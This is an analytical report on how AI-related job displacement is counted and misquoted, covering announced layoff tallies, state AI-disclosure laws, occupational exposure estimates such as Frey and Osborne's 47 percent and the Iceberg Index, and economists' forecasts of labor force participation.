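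Other losses never enter the count because a company that cuts a few jobs at a time, or leaves vacancies unfilled, usually announces nothing. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers, and 200 retire or leave for other jobs each year. If AI takes over their work and the insurer replaces none of them, it will have 800 handlers a year later without laying anyone off. SIEPR reports that human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring. The Challenger figure is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on displacement.

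### Reasons to blame AI and reasons to hide it

A company's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of their actual cause. The consultancy Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that some firms were blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. Its economists suspected these firms of presenting layoffs as "a good news story" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). Investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past overhiring.

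Martha Gimbel, who heads the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that tracks AI's effect on jobs, also thinks that AI gives chief executives an excuse. She says in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) that blaming AI lets them avoid admitting that they mishandled tariffs, falling immigration and other shocks. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, recommends reading past the headline of a layoff announcement. He finds that companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. He says of these companies, "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping."

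These arguments show that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but not how many do. Oxford Economics also argues that productivity growth should be accelerating if AI is replacing workers on a large scale, and that it generally isn't. The second claim is doubtful for the United States, where productivity has grown faster since 2022 than in the 2010s, though economists dispute why. Productivity data also can't show whether companies were telling the truth about the cuts in 2025. If AI had replaced all 54,836 workers with no loss of output, national output per worker would have risen by about 0.03 percent, far too little to notice.

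Sometimes AI is the reason for a layoff even though it doesn't take over the workers' tasks. SIEPR notes that some companies appear to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investments. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, has said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs is going to AI. A company that lays off a marketing team to pay for data centers can truthfully cite AI, but AI hasn't displaced the team if no AI system is doing its work.

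Companies also have a reason to stay silent about AI. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a repost of a WIRED article, points out that companies can damage their reputation by saying they are replacing people with machines. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but attributed the cuts to reducing bureaucracy. An outsider can't tell from the announcement whether that was the whole reason, and the same is true when a company blames AI.

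### AI cuts as a share of all separations

Employers attributed 17,375 job cuts to AI between January and September 2025, and Challenger recorded those attributions. Econofact's *Has AI already caused some job displacement?* (2025) answers "Yes", partly because of these cuts, but says that Challenger "directly attributed" them to AI. Econofact adds that they are a small fraction of labor market turnover, since there were 5.1 million separations in August 2025 alone. Separations include everyone who leaves an employer, whether they quit, retire or lose their job.

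That compares nine months of job cuts attributed to AI with one month of separations. The table uses monthly figures for both and adds a narrower benchmark from Oxford Economics, the 1.5 to 1.8 million workers who lose their jobs in a typical month. The percentages are rough because turnover changes over time.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts a month | Share of 5.1 million separations | Share of 1.5 to 1.8 million job losses |
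|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 1,900 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| January to November 2026 | 12,900 | 0.25% | 0.7% to 0.9% |
| May 2026 | 38,600 | 0.8% | 2.1% to 2.6% |

Even in the record month, announced AI cuts were between 2 and 3 percent of ordinary job losses, rather than 40 percent.

These figures don't prove that displacement is small. The AI figure omits the insurer that shrinks through attrition, and total separations include the 200 people who leave it as quits and retirements. Separations are also so numerous that almost any national change looks small by comparison. If AI eliminated 50,000 jobs a month and nothing offset the loss, that would be only 1 percent of separations, but it would wipe out payroll growth at its recent pace of 48,000 a month. If all the displaced workers kept looking for jobs, the unemployment rate would also rise by about a third of a percentage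 point in a year.

### Comparing net losses with gross layoffs

*Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors automation, applies the same kind of comparison to a much larger loss. It responds to predictions such as Senator Mark Warner's. He said that unemployment among recent graduates was 9 percent and would reach 30 or 35 percent before 2028. ITIF correctly points out that the rate was 5.6 percent in December 2025.

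ITIF then supposes that AI eliminates half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years. It puts these jobs at just under 15 percent of the labor force, so the loss would be about 2.6 million jobs a year. Employers lay off or fire around 20 million people in a normal year, and ITIF concludes that 2.6 million is "only about six weeks of routine labor market churn". (It is nearer seven.)

The arithmetic is roughly right, but the comparison makes the loss look harmless when it would be severe. Employers make most of those 20 million layoffs and firings while they or other employers are hiring, so the number of jobs changes little. In the hypothetical case, the 2.6 million jobs are gone. The right comparison is with the net change in employment:

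net change in jobs = hires − separations

At 48,000 a month, payrolls grow by about 576,000 a year. If AI eliminated 2.6 million jobs a year and nothing else changed, payrolls would instead shrink by about 2 million a year, or nearly 170,000 a month. Adding 2.6 million people to the 7.1 million unemployed in October 2026 would raise the unemployment rate from 4.1 to 5.7 percent in the first year. If the labor force stayed the same size and no new jobs replaced the old ones, the rate would reach almost 12 percent after five years of such losses.

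ITIF doesn't expect any of this to happen, and new jobs would probably offset some of the loss. Its better argument is that automation lowers prices or raises wages, which increases spending and creates work elsewhere. If that happened quickly enough, the net loss could be small. ITIF also argues that unemployed graduates would still spend money from their families or the government, so companies would have to hire. This is less convincing, because parents who support a graduate have less to spend on themselves. If either argument is correct, displaced workers can find new jobs, which can't be inferred from the number of ordinary layoffs.

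Two figures published by the economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs are easy to misread in a similar way. They counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that data centers had added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, sets the two against each other in a headline but warns that they aren't comparable. The first is a gross count of announced layoffs and the second is an estimate of how far construction employment has risen above its usual trend, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give AI's net effect on jobs. Goldman's own model of that effect, which covers industries that AI affects, estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

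Challenger's figures can't be used to calculate the net change in jobs either, because most employers never announce ordinary hiring. Employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people between January and November 2026, about 14,000 fewer than the number of job cuts, but about 72 percent of those planned hires were for seasonal jobs.

### Laws that require employers to report AI's role

Lawmakers already rely on Challenger's count. A report on AI and jobs from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), for example, cites Challenger's October figures. Several governments have tried to get better data by asking employers directly.

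In March 2025, New York began asking employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to their mass layoffs. The question is a mandatory part of the notice that employers must file under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, and those who answer yes must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

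This result is hard to reconcile with Challenger's count. New York accounted for 109,030 announced cuts in 2025. If employers there had blamed AI as often as employers did nationally, they would have attributed about 5,000 of those cuts to it. The state's question is also broader than Challenger's AI category, since it covers any automation that contributed to a layoff. Some companies may be leaving AI out of their official notices, and others may be exaggerating its role to investors. The figures don't establish which is more common.

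The notices also cover only large layoffs. A layoff generally qualifies if it affects at least 250 full-time workers, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's employees (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). A bank could replace 100 of the 1,000 people in an office with AI without having to file a notice. In January 2026 a state senator introduced a bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), that would write the disclosure requirement into the WARN Act itself.

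California has gone further with SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The law requires additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that it leaves the state's penalties and size thresholds unchanged, so layoffs below those thresholds will still go unreported. Giella counts three states that now require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs.

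A second New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Both houses passed it in June 2026, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by early September, when lawmakers were urging her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

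Warner and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. As introduced, it would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. Figures on unfilled vacancies would capture some of the displacement that Challenger misses. But employers would still decide what to attribute to AI, and a company that used AI to grow without creating new positions might have nothing to report.

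## Exposure estimates quoted as predictions of job loss

An exposure estimate describes the work AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it for that work. This differs from an employer's statement blaming AI for layoffs, which concerns jobs the employer plans to cut. To build an estimate, researchers judge how much of the work in each occupation a machine could do, then add up the results across the economy.

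Journalists and politicians have presented three exposure estimates as the number of jobs that AI will eliminate, or already can: 47 percent of American jobs (2013), 11.7 percent of the workforce (2025) and nearly 100 million jobs (2025). All three start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of almost 1,000 occupations. But they can't be compared with each other, because they measure different things. The 47 percent is a share of jobs, the 11.7 percent is actually a share of wages, and the 100 million is a number of jobs that Senate staff calculated from ratings of individual tasks.

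### How Frey and Osborne got 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computerization. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. Two Australian economists, Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, break the method into four steps:

1. In early 2013, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts labeled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They gave 37 of the 70 a 1.
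2. The two researchers picked nine O*NET characteristics that they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then trained a classifier, a statistical model that learned to predict the labels from those characteristics.
3. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability between 0 and 1 of being fully automatable.
4. They called every occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 "high risk" and added up everyone who worked in one in 2010.

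An occupation that scores 0.71 therefore adds all its workers to the total, and one that scores 0.69 adds none. The 0.7 cutoff is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the total for other cutoffs, with slightly different employment data:

| Cutoff for "high risk" | Share of US jobs at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% |
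| 0.9 | 31.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% |

The hand labels matter even more, because the classifier had nothing else to learn from. Coelli and Borland suspect that the experts who assigned them knew little about some of the occupations. For example, the experts labeled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although that work includes interviewing a client's staff. They also had to assume that the data would be available, although gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs. And the classifier gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that demand manual dexterity, which was supposed to make jobs harder to automate.

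In a later article, *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) defend the classifier by noting that it mostly predicted the experts' labels for occupations it had not been trained on. That shows it had learned the experts' judgments, but not that the experts were right. In one case, Osborne and Frey side with the classifier against the experts, who had labeled waiters not automatable. They take the later opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the classifier was right, but one chain shows only that a restaurant can run without waiters.

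### Whether it was a prediction

Osborne and Frey estimated how many existing jobs were automatable "from a technological capabilities point of view", over an unspecified number of years. They wrote in the original paper, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," and in 2018 they wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction." Their estimate left out wages, regulation and whether employers want the technology, all of which also affect how many jobs are lost.

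Anyone who wrote that 47 percent of jobs would disappear had misread the paper, but its wording made the mistake easy. Coelli and Borland point out that it also describes the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations likely to go "relatively soon", and mentions "perhaps a decade or two". Frey has also been inconsistent. In a 2020 interview with the New Statesman, he called the study "the most methodologically solid prediction out there" but also complained that people confused jobs at risk of automation with jobs that will be automated.

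### Lower estimates and a test against employment

Other researchers used the same hand labels and got much lower estimates. A group at the University of Mannheim put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9 percent. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put it at 14 percent across its members. Both used a survey that asks individual workers about their tasks, so two people with the same job title can get different risk estimates. For example, the job of a bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients is harder to automate than that of one who only enters invoices.

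The idea is sensible, but it may not explain the lower numbers. The survey has only 39 broad occupation groups, which Coelli and Borland think accounts for most of the gap between 9 and 47 percent. Osborne and Frey object that the Mannheim model also uses workers' sex, education and income, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate appears safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

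The gap between the estimates also depends on the cutoff. The OECD found that another 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, so lowering the cutoff to 50 percent would raise its share from 14 to 46 percent. The same change would raise the share for the 2013 scores from 47 to 64 percent. The gap would still be large, and the two figures cover different countries, but it would be much smaller than before. The lower figures are exposure estimates as well, so quoting 9 percent as a forecast of job loss would also be a mistake.

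Coelli and Borland then tested whether, among 701 occupations, those with higher 2013 scores had grown more slowly between 2013 and 2018. They didn't test whether 47 percent of jobs had vanished, which would have been unfair to a study of technical potential.

Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The relationship between risk and employment growth was significant when the analysis used the full range of probabilities instead of a single cutoff. It mostly disappeared after the analysis accounted for an older distinction, between routine and non-routine work. Employment in routine office and sales occupations grew by about 1 percent, compared with 11 or 12 percent elsewhere. The scores identified some slow-growing occupations, but mainly ones that economists already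 expected to grow slowly.

The scores for individual occupations could be badly wrong. The classifier put personal care aides at high risk, but their number nearly doubled in five years, to more than 2 million. This shows that the scores were a poor guide to which jobs would go first, though it doesn't rule out large losses later, since the technology might take two decades to spread.

### Use in policy and Finland's basic income trial

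By August 2019 other works had cited the study more than 4,100 times. Researchers applied its scores to countries including Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Africa, and the World Bank applied them to 40 developing countries. According to the New Statesman, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted the method, and the Bank arrived at a figure of 35 percent of British jobs. These figures all rest on the same 70 hand labels, so a new country's figure is not independent confirmation, though it could look like it.

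Olli Kangas, one of the main designers of Finland's basic income trial, also cited the study. The trial was a poor test for a world without enough work, although people sometimes remember it as preparation for one. It ran from January 2017 to December 2018 under Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's government. According to VATT, a Finnish economic research institute, the official aim was to study how social security could adapt to changes in working life, which is much broader than preparing for mass automation.

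Kangas explains in *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment* that everyone who received the payment was already unemployed and on basic benefits. The trial could therefore show whether unemployed people behave differently when they get money without conditions, but not what a country should do if nearly half its jobs disappeared. Kangas also mentions much speculation about why Finland ran the trial, so his citing the 47 percent is weak evidence that the number led to it. Frey himself opposes a universal basic income and prefers a negative income tax, which pays only people whose income falls below a set level.

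### What the Iceberg Index measures

The 11.7 percent, from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), is instead an estimate of how much of the country's pay goes to skills that AI tools can perform. The paper comes from Project Iceberg, a group that includes researchers from MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a legislator from North Carolina and staff of Utah's AI policy office.

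The researchers began with the skills that O*NET lists for 923 occupations. They catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools, including coding assistants and office automation software, and had a language model infer from each tool's description which skills it could perform. People reviewed the results. A skill counts as automatable if tools exist that a language model can use to do the relevant tasks. The researchers scored each occupation by weighting its skills by importance and prevalence, then used employment and wages to combine the scores into a national figure.

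If an occupation's workers earn a total of $10 billion a year and AI tools can perform skills that account for $1.2 billion of that, the occupation scores 12 percent. Project Iceberg's FAQ page, *The Iceberg Index*, explains that a 12 percent score means 12 percent of the occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs". Nationally, the exposed skills are worth about $1.2 trillion a year.

The index assumes that if AI can use a skill in one occupation, it can use it in every other. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the index an upper bound. But the index is too low in other ways, because they counted only tools already in production and left out robots and any ability that the newest models had shown only in tests.

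### The 2.2 percent for visible adoption

The same paper gives a smaller figure, 2.2 percent of wage value or $211 billion, for computing and technology occupations. The researchers call the smaller figure visible AI adoption, the tip of the iceberg, and the 11.7 percent the hidden mass below the surface.

But the 2.2 percent is an exposure figure for the occupations where AI use is most concentrated, not a measurement of how much people use AI. To check it, the researchers sorted the states into three groups by exposure in technology jobs, and again by how much people there used Anthropic's Claude. The groups matched for 69 percent of states, compared with about a third expected by chance. That is decent evidence that the smaller index shows where people use AI. The researchers did not run a similar check on the 11.7 percent.

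The claim that hidden exposure is five times larger may also be too low. The $211 billion works out to about $111,000 for each of the paper's 1.9 million technology workers, which appears to be their entire pay, not just the part for skills that AI can perform. If so, the paper compares all the pay in technology jobs with only part of the pay in other jobs, and the true ratio is larger than five.

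The iceberg metaphor also suggests that the hidden part will eventually surface as lost jobs. The paper's comparison to maps of earthquake zones is better, because those maps show where the danger is but not when an earthquake will happen.

### From wages to workers AI "can already replace"

Most news coverage in November 2025 reported a share of wages as a share of workers. heise online's *Iceberg Index* reported that "11.7 percent of US workers could already be replaced by artificial intelligence today". CBS News' *AI can already do the work of 12% of America's workforce* is more accurate, since it refers to work and quotes the researchers' statement that financial analysts "will not disappear". A reader who saw only the headline could still think that AI can do the entire jobs of 12% of workers.

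Smith (2025) made three mistakes in *MIT report*, an article in Fortune. His headline claimed that AI can "replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". He wrote that the exposed part of the labor market represents 151 million workers, which is the number in the entire simulation. He also wrote that the study covers jobs where AI is as cheap as human labor or cheaper, but the index includes no cost test. That last error matters because a job that AI can do only at twice the price of human labor is in no immediate danger. Further down, under the heading "A key caveat", Smith explained that the figure isn't a prediction that jobs will disappear on a set timetable, but he repeated that it reflects "economic feasibility".

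Even if AI took over whole jobs, 11.7 percent of wages would equal 11.7 percent of workers only if the exposed jobs paid the average wage. Finance and professional services pay more than that, so the same share of wages would represent fewer workers. More importantly, the exposed skills are spread across jobs that also require other skills. Every worker could have 11.7 percent of their work exposed without AI being able to do anyone's whole job.

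The researchers contributed to the confusion by stating in their paper, without a source, that more than 100,000 job losses in 2025 "were linked to AI restructuring". That is roughly twice the number of AI-attributed cuts that Challenger counted for the whole year. But the researchers were clear about the index itself. Another version of the paper, *The Iceberg Index* (2025), has "Skills-centered Exposure" in its subtitle instead of "Workforce Exposure", which makes the misreading less likely.

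### How Tennessee used the index

PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce* reported that Tennessee had already incorporated the findings into its statewide AI plan. Smith describes a looser connection, writing that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah had begun using the platform to evaluate how AI might change their workforces and to inform their action plans.

The index can help a state choose which workers to talk to first about training, even without knowing whether any of them will lose their jobs. Tennessee, for example, scores only 1.3 percent on technology jobs but 11.6 percent overall, largely because its factories and supply chains employ many administrators and coordinators. A state that associates automation with robots on the assembly line might not think of offering training to factory office staff.

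Tennessee can't use the index to work out how many people to retrain, though, or by when. Small differences between states don't mean much either. Chopra and colleagues give Ohio's score as 11.8 percent in one place, which is above Tennessee's, and 11.34 percent in another, which is below it.

### The Senate staff report

The Senate figure is different because the staff who produced it turned exposure into job losses themselves. The Senate HELP Committee's minority staff released *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* in October 2025 at the request of Bernie Sanders, the committee's ranking member. The report warned that AI and automation "could destroy nearly 100 million" US jobs in a decade. That is about 60 percent of all payroll jobs.

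The staff took 15,638 task descriptions from O*NET, covering 774 occupations, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to rate whether technology could automate each task in the next ten years. The possible ratings were not at all, partially, fully, or with a person still involved. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They then converted each score to "a percentage of employees displaced" and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation, which gave a total of 97 million across all the occupations.

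The report doesn't explain how the staff made that conversion, although the whole job-loss estimate depends on it. The estimated share of jobs replaced is 89 percent for fast food and counter workers, 64 percent for accountants and 40 percent for registered nurses. The tables list 1,309,563 nursing jobs replaced, a figure far more precise than a model-generated guess about the next ten years can be.

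GPT-4.1 was also an odd choice for making forecasts. It could sort thousands of tasks quickly and consistently, but it was no special source of information about what machines would be able to do by 2035 or what they would cost. The staff reported no check of its ratings against human experts or past automation. They cited other alarming numbers alongside their own, but in different units. McKinsey's 60 to 70 percent, for instance, is a share of employees' time, and the 46 percent from OpenAI researchers is the share of jobs in which language models could affect more than half the tasks.

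The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis reflects "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represents one possible future, in which companies push hard to replace workers. This makes the 97 million figure closer to a conditional forecast, but the condition is easy to miss because the report's subtitle omits it and the tables are headed "ChatGPT's prediction". Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* mentions that the analysis came from ChatGPT but leaves out the staff's warnings.

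The report supports policies including a 32-hour workweek with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, an end to tax breaks for automation, seats for workers on corporate boards, and a requirement that large companies give workers at least 20 percent of their stock. The case for most of these, such as the shorter workweek, doesn't depend on the 97 million estimate, because the staff also cite decades of stagnant pay and rising profits. The case for the robot tax depends on it more, since taxing automation is harder to justify if automation mostly makes people more productive.

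Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, attacked the way the staff converted tasks into people. As he understood the method, they assumed that if AI could do 60 or 70 percent of a job's tasks, 60 or 70 percent of the workers would lose their jobs, though he admitted that the description was too vague for him to be sure. Pethokoukis, whose newsletter argues for faster economic growth, is right that this step needs a justification, but two of his other points are weaker. He asked ChatGPT to judge the report's method and published its harsh answer, which is no better as evidence than its answers about jobs. He also noted that nearly 2 million jobs disappear every month anyway, usually while more are created, which repeats ITIF's mistake of comparing a net loss with ordinary turnover.

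### Why half the tasks isn't half the jobs

Suppose a large law firm employs 100 paralegals, who spend half their time on tasks that AI could do, such as summarizing documents. Their exposure is 50 percent. The number of paralegals the firm needs depends on three other things as well:

paralegals needed = 100 × amount of work × (1 − exposed share × share done with AI × time saved)

A value of 1 for the amount of work means that it stays the same. The exposed share is always 0.5 in the table, and the other values vary.

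| What happens | Exposed work done with AI | Time saved on it | Amount of work | Paralegals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the exposed work and nobody checks it | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 50 |
| Paralegals check and correct what AI produces | 100% | 60% | 1.0 | 70 |
| They also keep doing half of it by hand | 50% | 60% | 1.0 | 85 |
| Lower prices then bring in a fifth more work | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 102 |
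| AI does all of it, and clients start doing some work themselves | 100% | 100% | 0.8 | 40 |

With the same exposure score, the firm might need as few as 40 paralegals or as many as 102. The score isn't an upper limit on job losses, since the firm loses more than 50 percent of its paralegals in the last case. If the Senate staff converted scores to job losses one for one, as Pethokoukis supposed, they assumed the first row's outcome for every occupation in the country.

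The Senate HELP Committee minority staff turned a score for nurses into a prediction of 1.3 million lost jobs. Chopra and colleagues give hospital paperwork as an example of work that AI can take over so that nurses spend more time with patients. A hospital that is short of nurses is more likely to use AI this way than to cut jobs. Managers at a hospital that is short of money might instead use the saved hours to employ fewer nurses, even though the task ratings are the same in both hospitals.

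### Exposure as an early warning

Defenders of exposure measures can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that governments will be late if they wait for displacement to show up in the unemployment rate. Chopra (2026), in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*, argues that the work inside a job changes long before the job title does, while employment, wages and economic output hold steady. An exposure score can show, while there is still time to train people, where that change might happen.

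Reasoning about tasks has worked as a warning in the past, though only over decades and without much precision. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted, from what computers were good at, that routine jobs would decline. Osborne and Frey point out that he was right, though he gave no date, and that researchers confirmed in 2003 that such jobs had been disappearing since 1980. Even Coelli and Borland's test fits this pattern, because employment after 2013 grew slowest in routine office work.

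Chopra's own evidence is less convincing. He notes that unemployment, income and economic output explain only about 5 percent of the differences in exposure between states, and concludes that the usual statistics are missing something. But unemployment would be just as unrelated to exposure if exposure had no effect on jobs. To show that the index gives early warning, researchers would have to find that places or occupations with high scores later lost more jobs.

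Exposure scores can also lead to warnings for the wrong workers. In the 2013 scores, the most exposed workers tended to have less education and lower pay, and the scores were based partly on the assumption that originality and social skill are obstacles to automation. In 2025, the Iceberg Index found exposure in finance, administration and professional services. Someone who took the 2013 scores as career advice might have left personal care, which was growing fast, for the kind of office work that language models are now good at.

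Progress in AI has also made some of the criticism outdated. In 2019 Coelli and Borland doubted that accounting could be automated because it involves interpreting information, which economists then thought AI could not do. Language models now do much of that interpretation. AI agents can also finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 11.7 percent estimate is based on the tools of 2025, so it probably understates what AI can do at the end of 2026.

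The paralegal example is also less reassuring when exposure is higher. If AI does half the work unaided, the firm needs twice as much work to keep all 100 paralegals busy. If AI does 90 percent, it needs ten times as much. Demand might double when prices fall, but it rarely grows tenfold. The gap between exposure and job loss therefore narrows as AI becomes able to do nearly all of a job, though employers still have to adopt it. It is also a mistake to dismiss every new exposure estimate because the 47 percent "never happened". Frey and Osborne never forecast that 47 percent of jobs would disappear, and the two decades they mentioned aren't over until 2033.

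The safest approach is to use these scores to rank occupations and employment data to count jobs, as in the studies of young workers in AI-exposed jobs.

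## Forecasts of participation and employment to 2030 and beyond

Unlike exposure scores, forecasts give a number and a date, so events can eventually prove them wrong. They are also easy to misquote, because each depends on a starting level, an assumed population and sometimes a scenario, and headlines tend to leave these out.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Karger works at the Chicago Fed and Kuusela at the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

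Each forecaster gave an overall forecast of the participation rate and one for each of three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but the scenarios don't specify how many employers use it.

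These are the median forecasts of participation at the beginning of 2030 and of 2050:

| Group | 2030 | 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median economist expected participation to fall by 1.6 percentage points in five years, from 62.6 percent in January 2025. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. AI agents can already finish many software projects that take a person a day, so a 39 percent chance of the slow scenario now looks too high, at least for software.

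The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts into one distribution, the 10th to 90th percentile range was 56.9 to 65.2 percent for 2030 and about 45 to 65 percent for 2050 with rapid progress. Most of the disagreement about the long run was over how very capable AI would affect the economy, so people who assumed the same rapid progress could still expect very different labor markets.

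Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which made the participation forecasts more extreme. But reweighting can't fix every bias. Economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may expect more from AI than those who declined.

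### Comparison with official projections

Karger and colleagues describe the overall forecasts as small declines "consistent with demographic shifts". That is mostly right for 2030. The median economist expected participation of 61.5 percent in the slow scenario, so 1.1 points of the 1.6-point fall in the overall forecast would happen even if AI progressed slowly. The other half point reflects the chance of faster progress.

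Official projections for the years around 2030 are somewhat higher. BLS expected participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2024 to 61.1 percent in 2034, and a steady decline would put it at about 61.8 percent at the beginning of 2030. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects an even slower decline, from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, and attributes it to the changing makeup of the population. The two agencies' projections for 2034 differ by almost a percentage point, which is more than the half-point effect that the economists' answers imply AI will have by 2030.

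According to Karger and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects labor force participation to average 62.1 percent between 2046 and 2050. The median economist expected 58.3 percent in 2050 overall, and 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow. The demographic change that CBO projects can't account for a fall to 59.2 percent. The economists may have extended the decline of the past two decades, when participation fell from 66.0 to 62.6 percent, or expected people of a given age to work less for reasons other than AI.

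The BLS projection is also a good example of a composition effect. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) breaks it down by age:

| Age group | 2024 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 55.9% | 53.6% |
| 25–54 | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| 55–64 | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| 65–74 | 27.1% | 29.6% |
| 75 and over | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| All aged 55 and over | 38.4% | 36.9% |

Participation is projected to rise in each of the three oldest age groups but fall among people aged 55 and over as a whole, because a larger share of them will be over 75. When age groups are weighted by their rough population shares, the rises among older people slightly outweigh the falls among younger people, so aging explains the whole projected decline in overall participation.

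Indeed Hiring Lab calls people aged 16 to 24 the largest contributors to the decline in participation. Their rate falls the most, by 2.3 points, but they are only about a seventh of the adult population, so the drop removes roughly 900,000 people from the labor force. The much smaller drop in the rate for prime-age adults removes about a million.

### "1.6 percent" as the effect of AI

In the Futurism article *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, Wilkins presented the economists' overall forecast as a forecast about AI. He introduced it with the words "When it comes to AI replacing human jobs" and wrote that the median economist expected a 1.6 percent decrease in participation over the next five years, but he didn't mention aging.

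The economists' answers suggest that AI accounts for about a third of the fall. Among 270 million adults, a fall of 1.6 points means about 4.3 million fewer people in the labor force, and the half point connected with AI is about 1.35 million of them. Someone who read only that the forecasts were "consistent with demographic shifts" could miss this substantial effect.

Wilkins also gave the decrease in percent when he meant percentage points. A 1.6 percent decrease from 62.6 percent would leave participation at 61.6 percent, but the forecast was 61.0 percent, a decrease of 2.6 percent. Because he gave the current rate as 61.9 percent, even a reader who corrected the unit would subtract 1.6 from the wrong number and get 60.3 percent.

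### Ten million "lost jobs"

The more dramatic figure comes from the forecast for 2050. The trade magazine Human Resources Director ran an article titled *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The headline leaves out that the figure applies only if AI progress is rapid. The article gives this condition in its second paragraph and adds near the end that economists put the chance of rapid progress at about 14 percent.

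Karger and colleagues explain in a footnote how they got the number. They started from the February 2026 participation rate of 62 percent and compared two of the economists' scenarios:

- With rapid AI progress, participation falls to 55.0 percent by 2050, a drop of 7.0 points.
- With slow AI progress, it falls to 59.2 percent, a drop of 2.8 points.
- The difference is 4.2 points, or 60 percent of the larger drop.
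- In an adult population of 270 million, 4.2 points is 11.3 million people.

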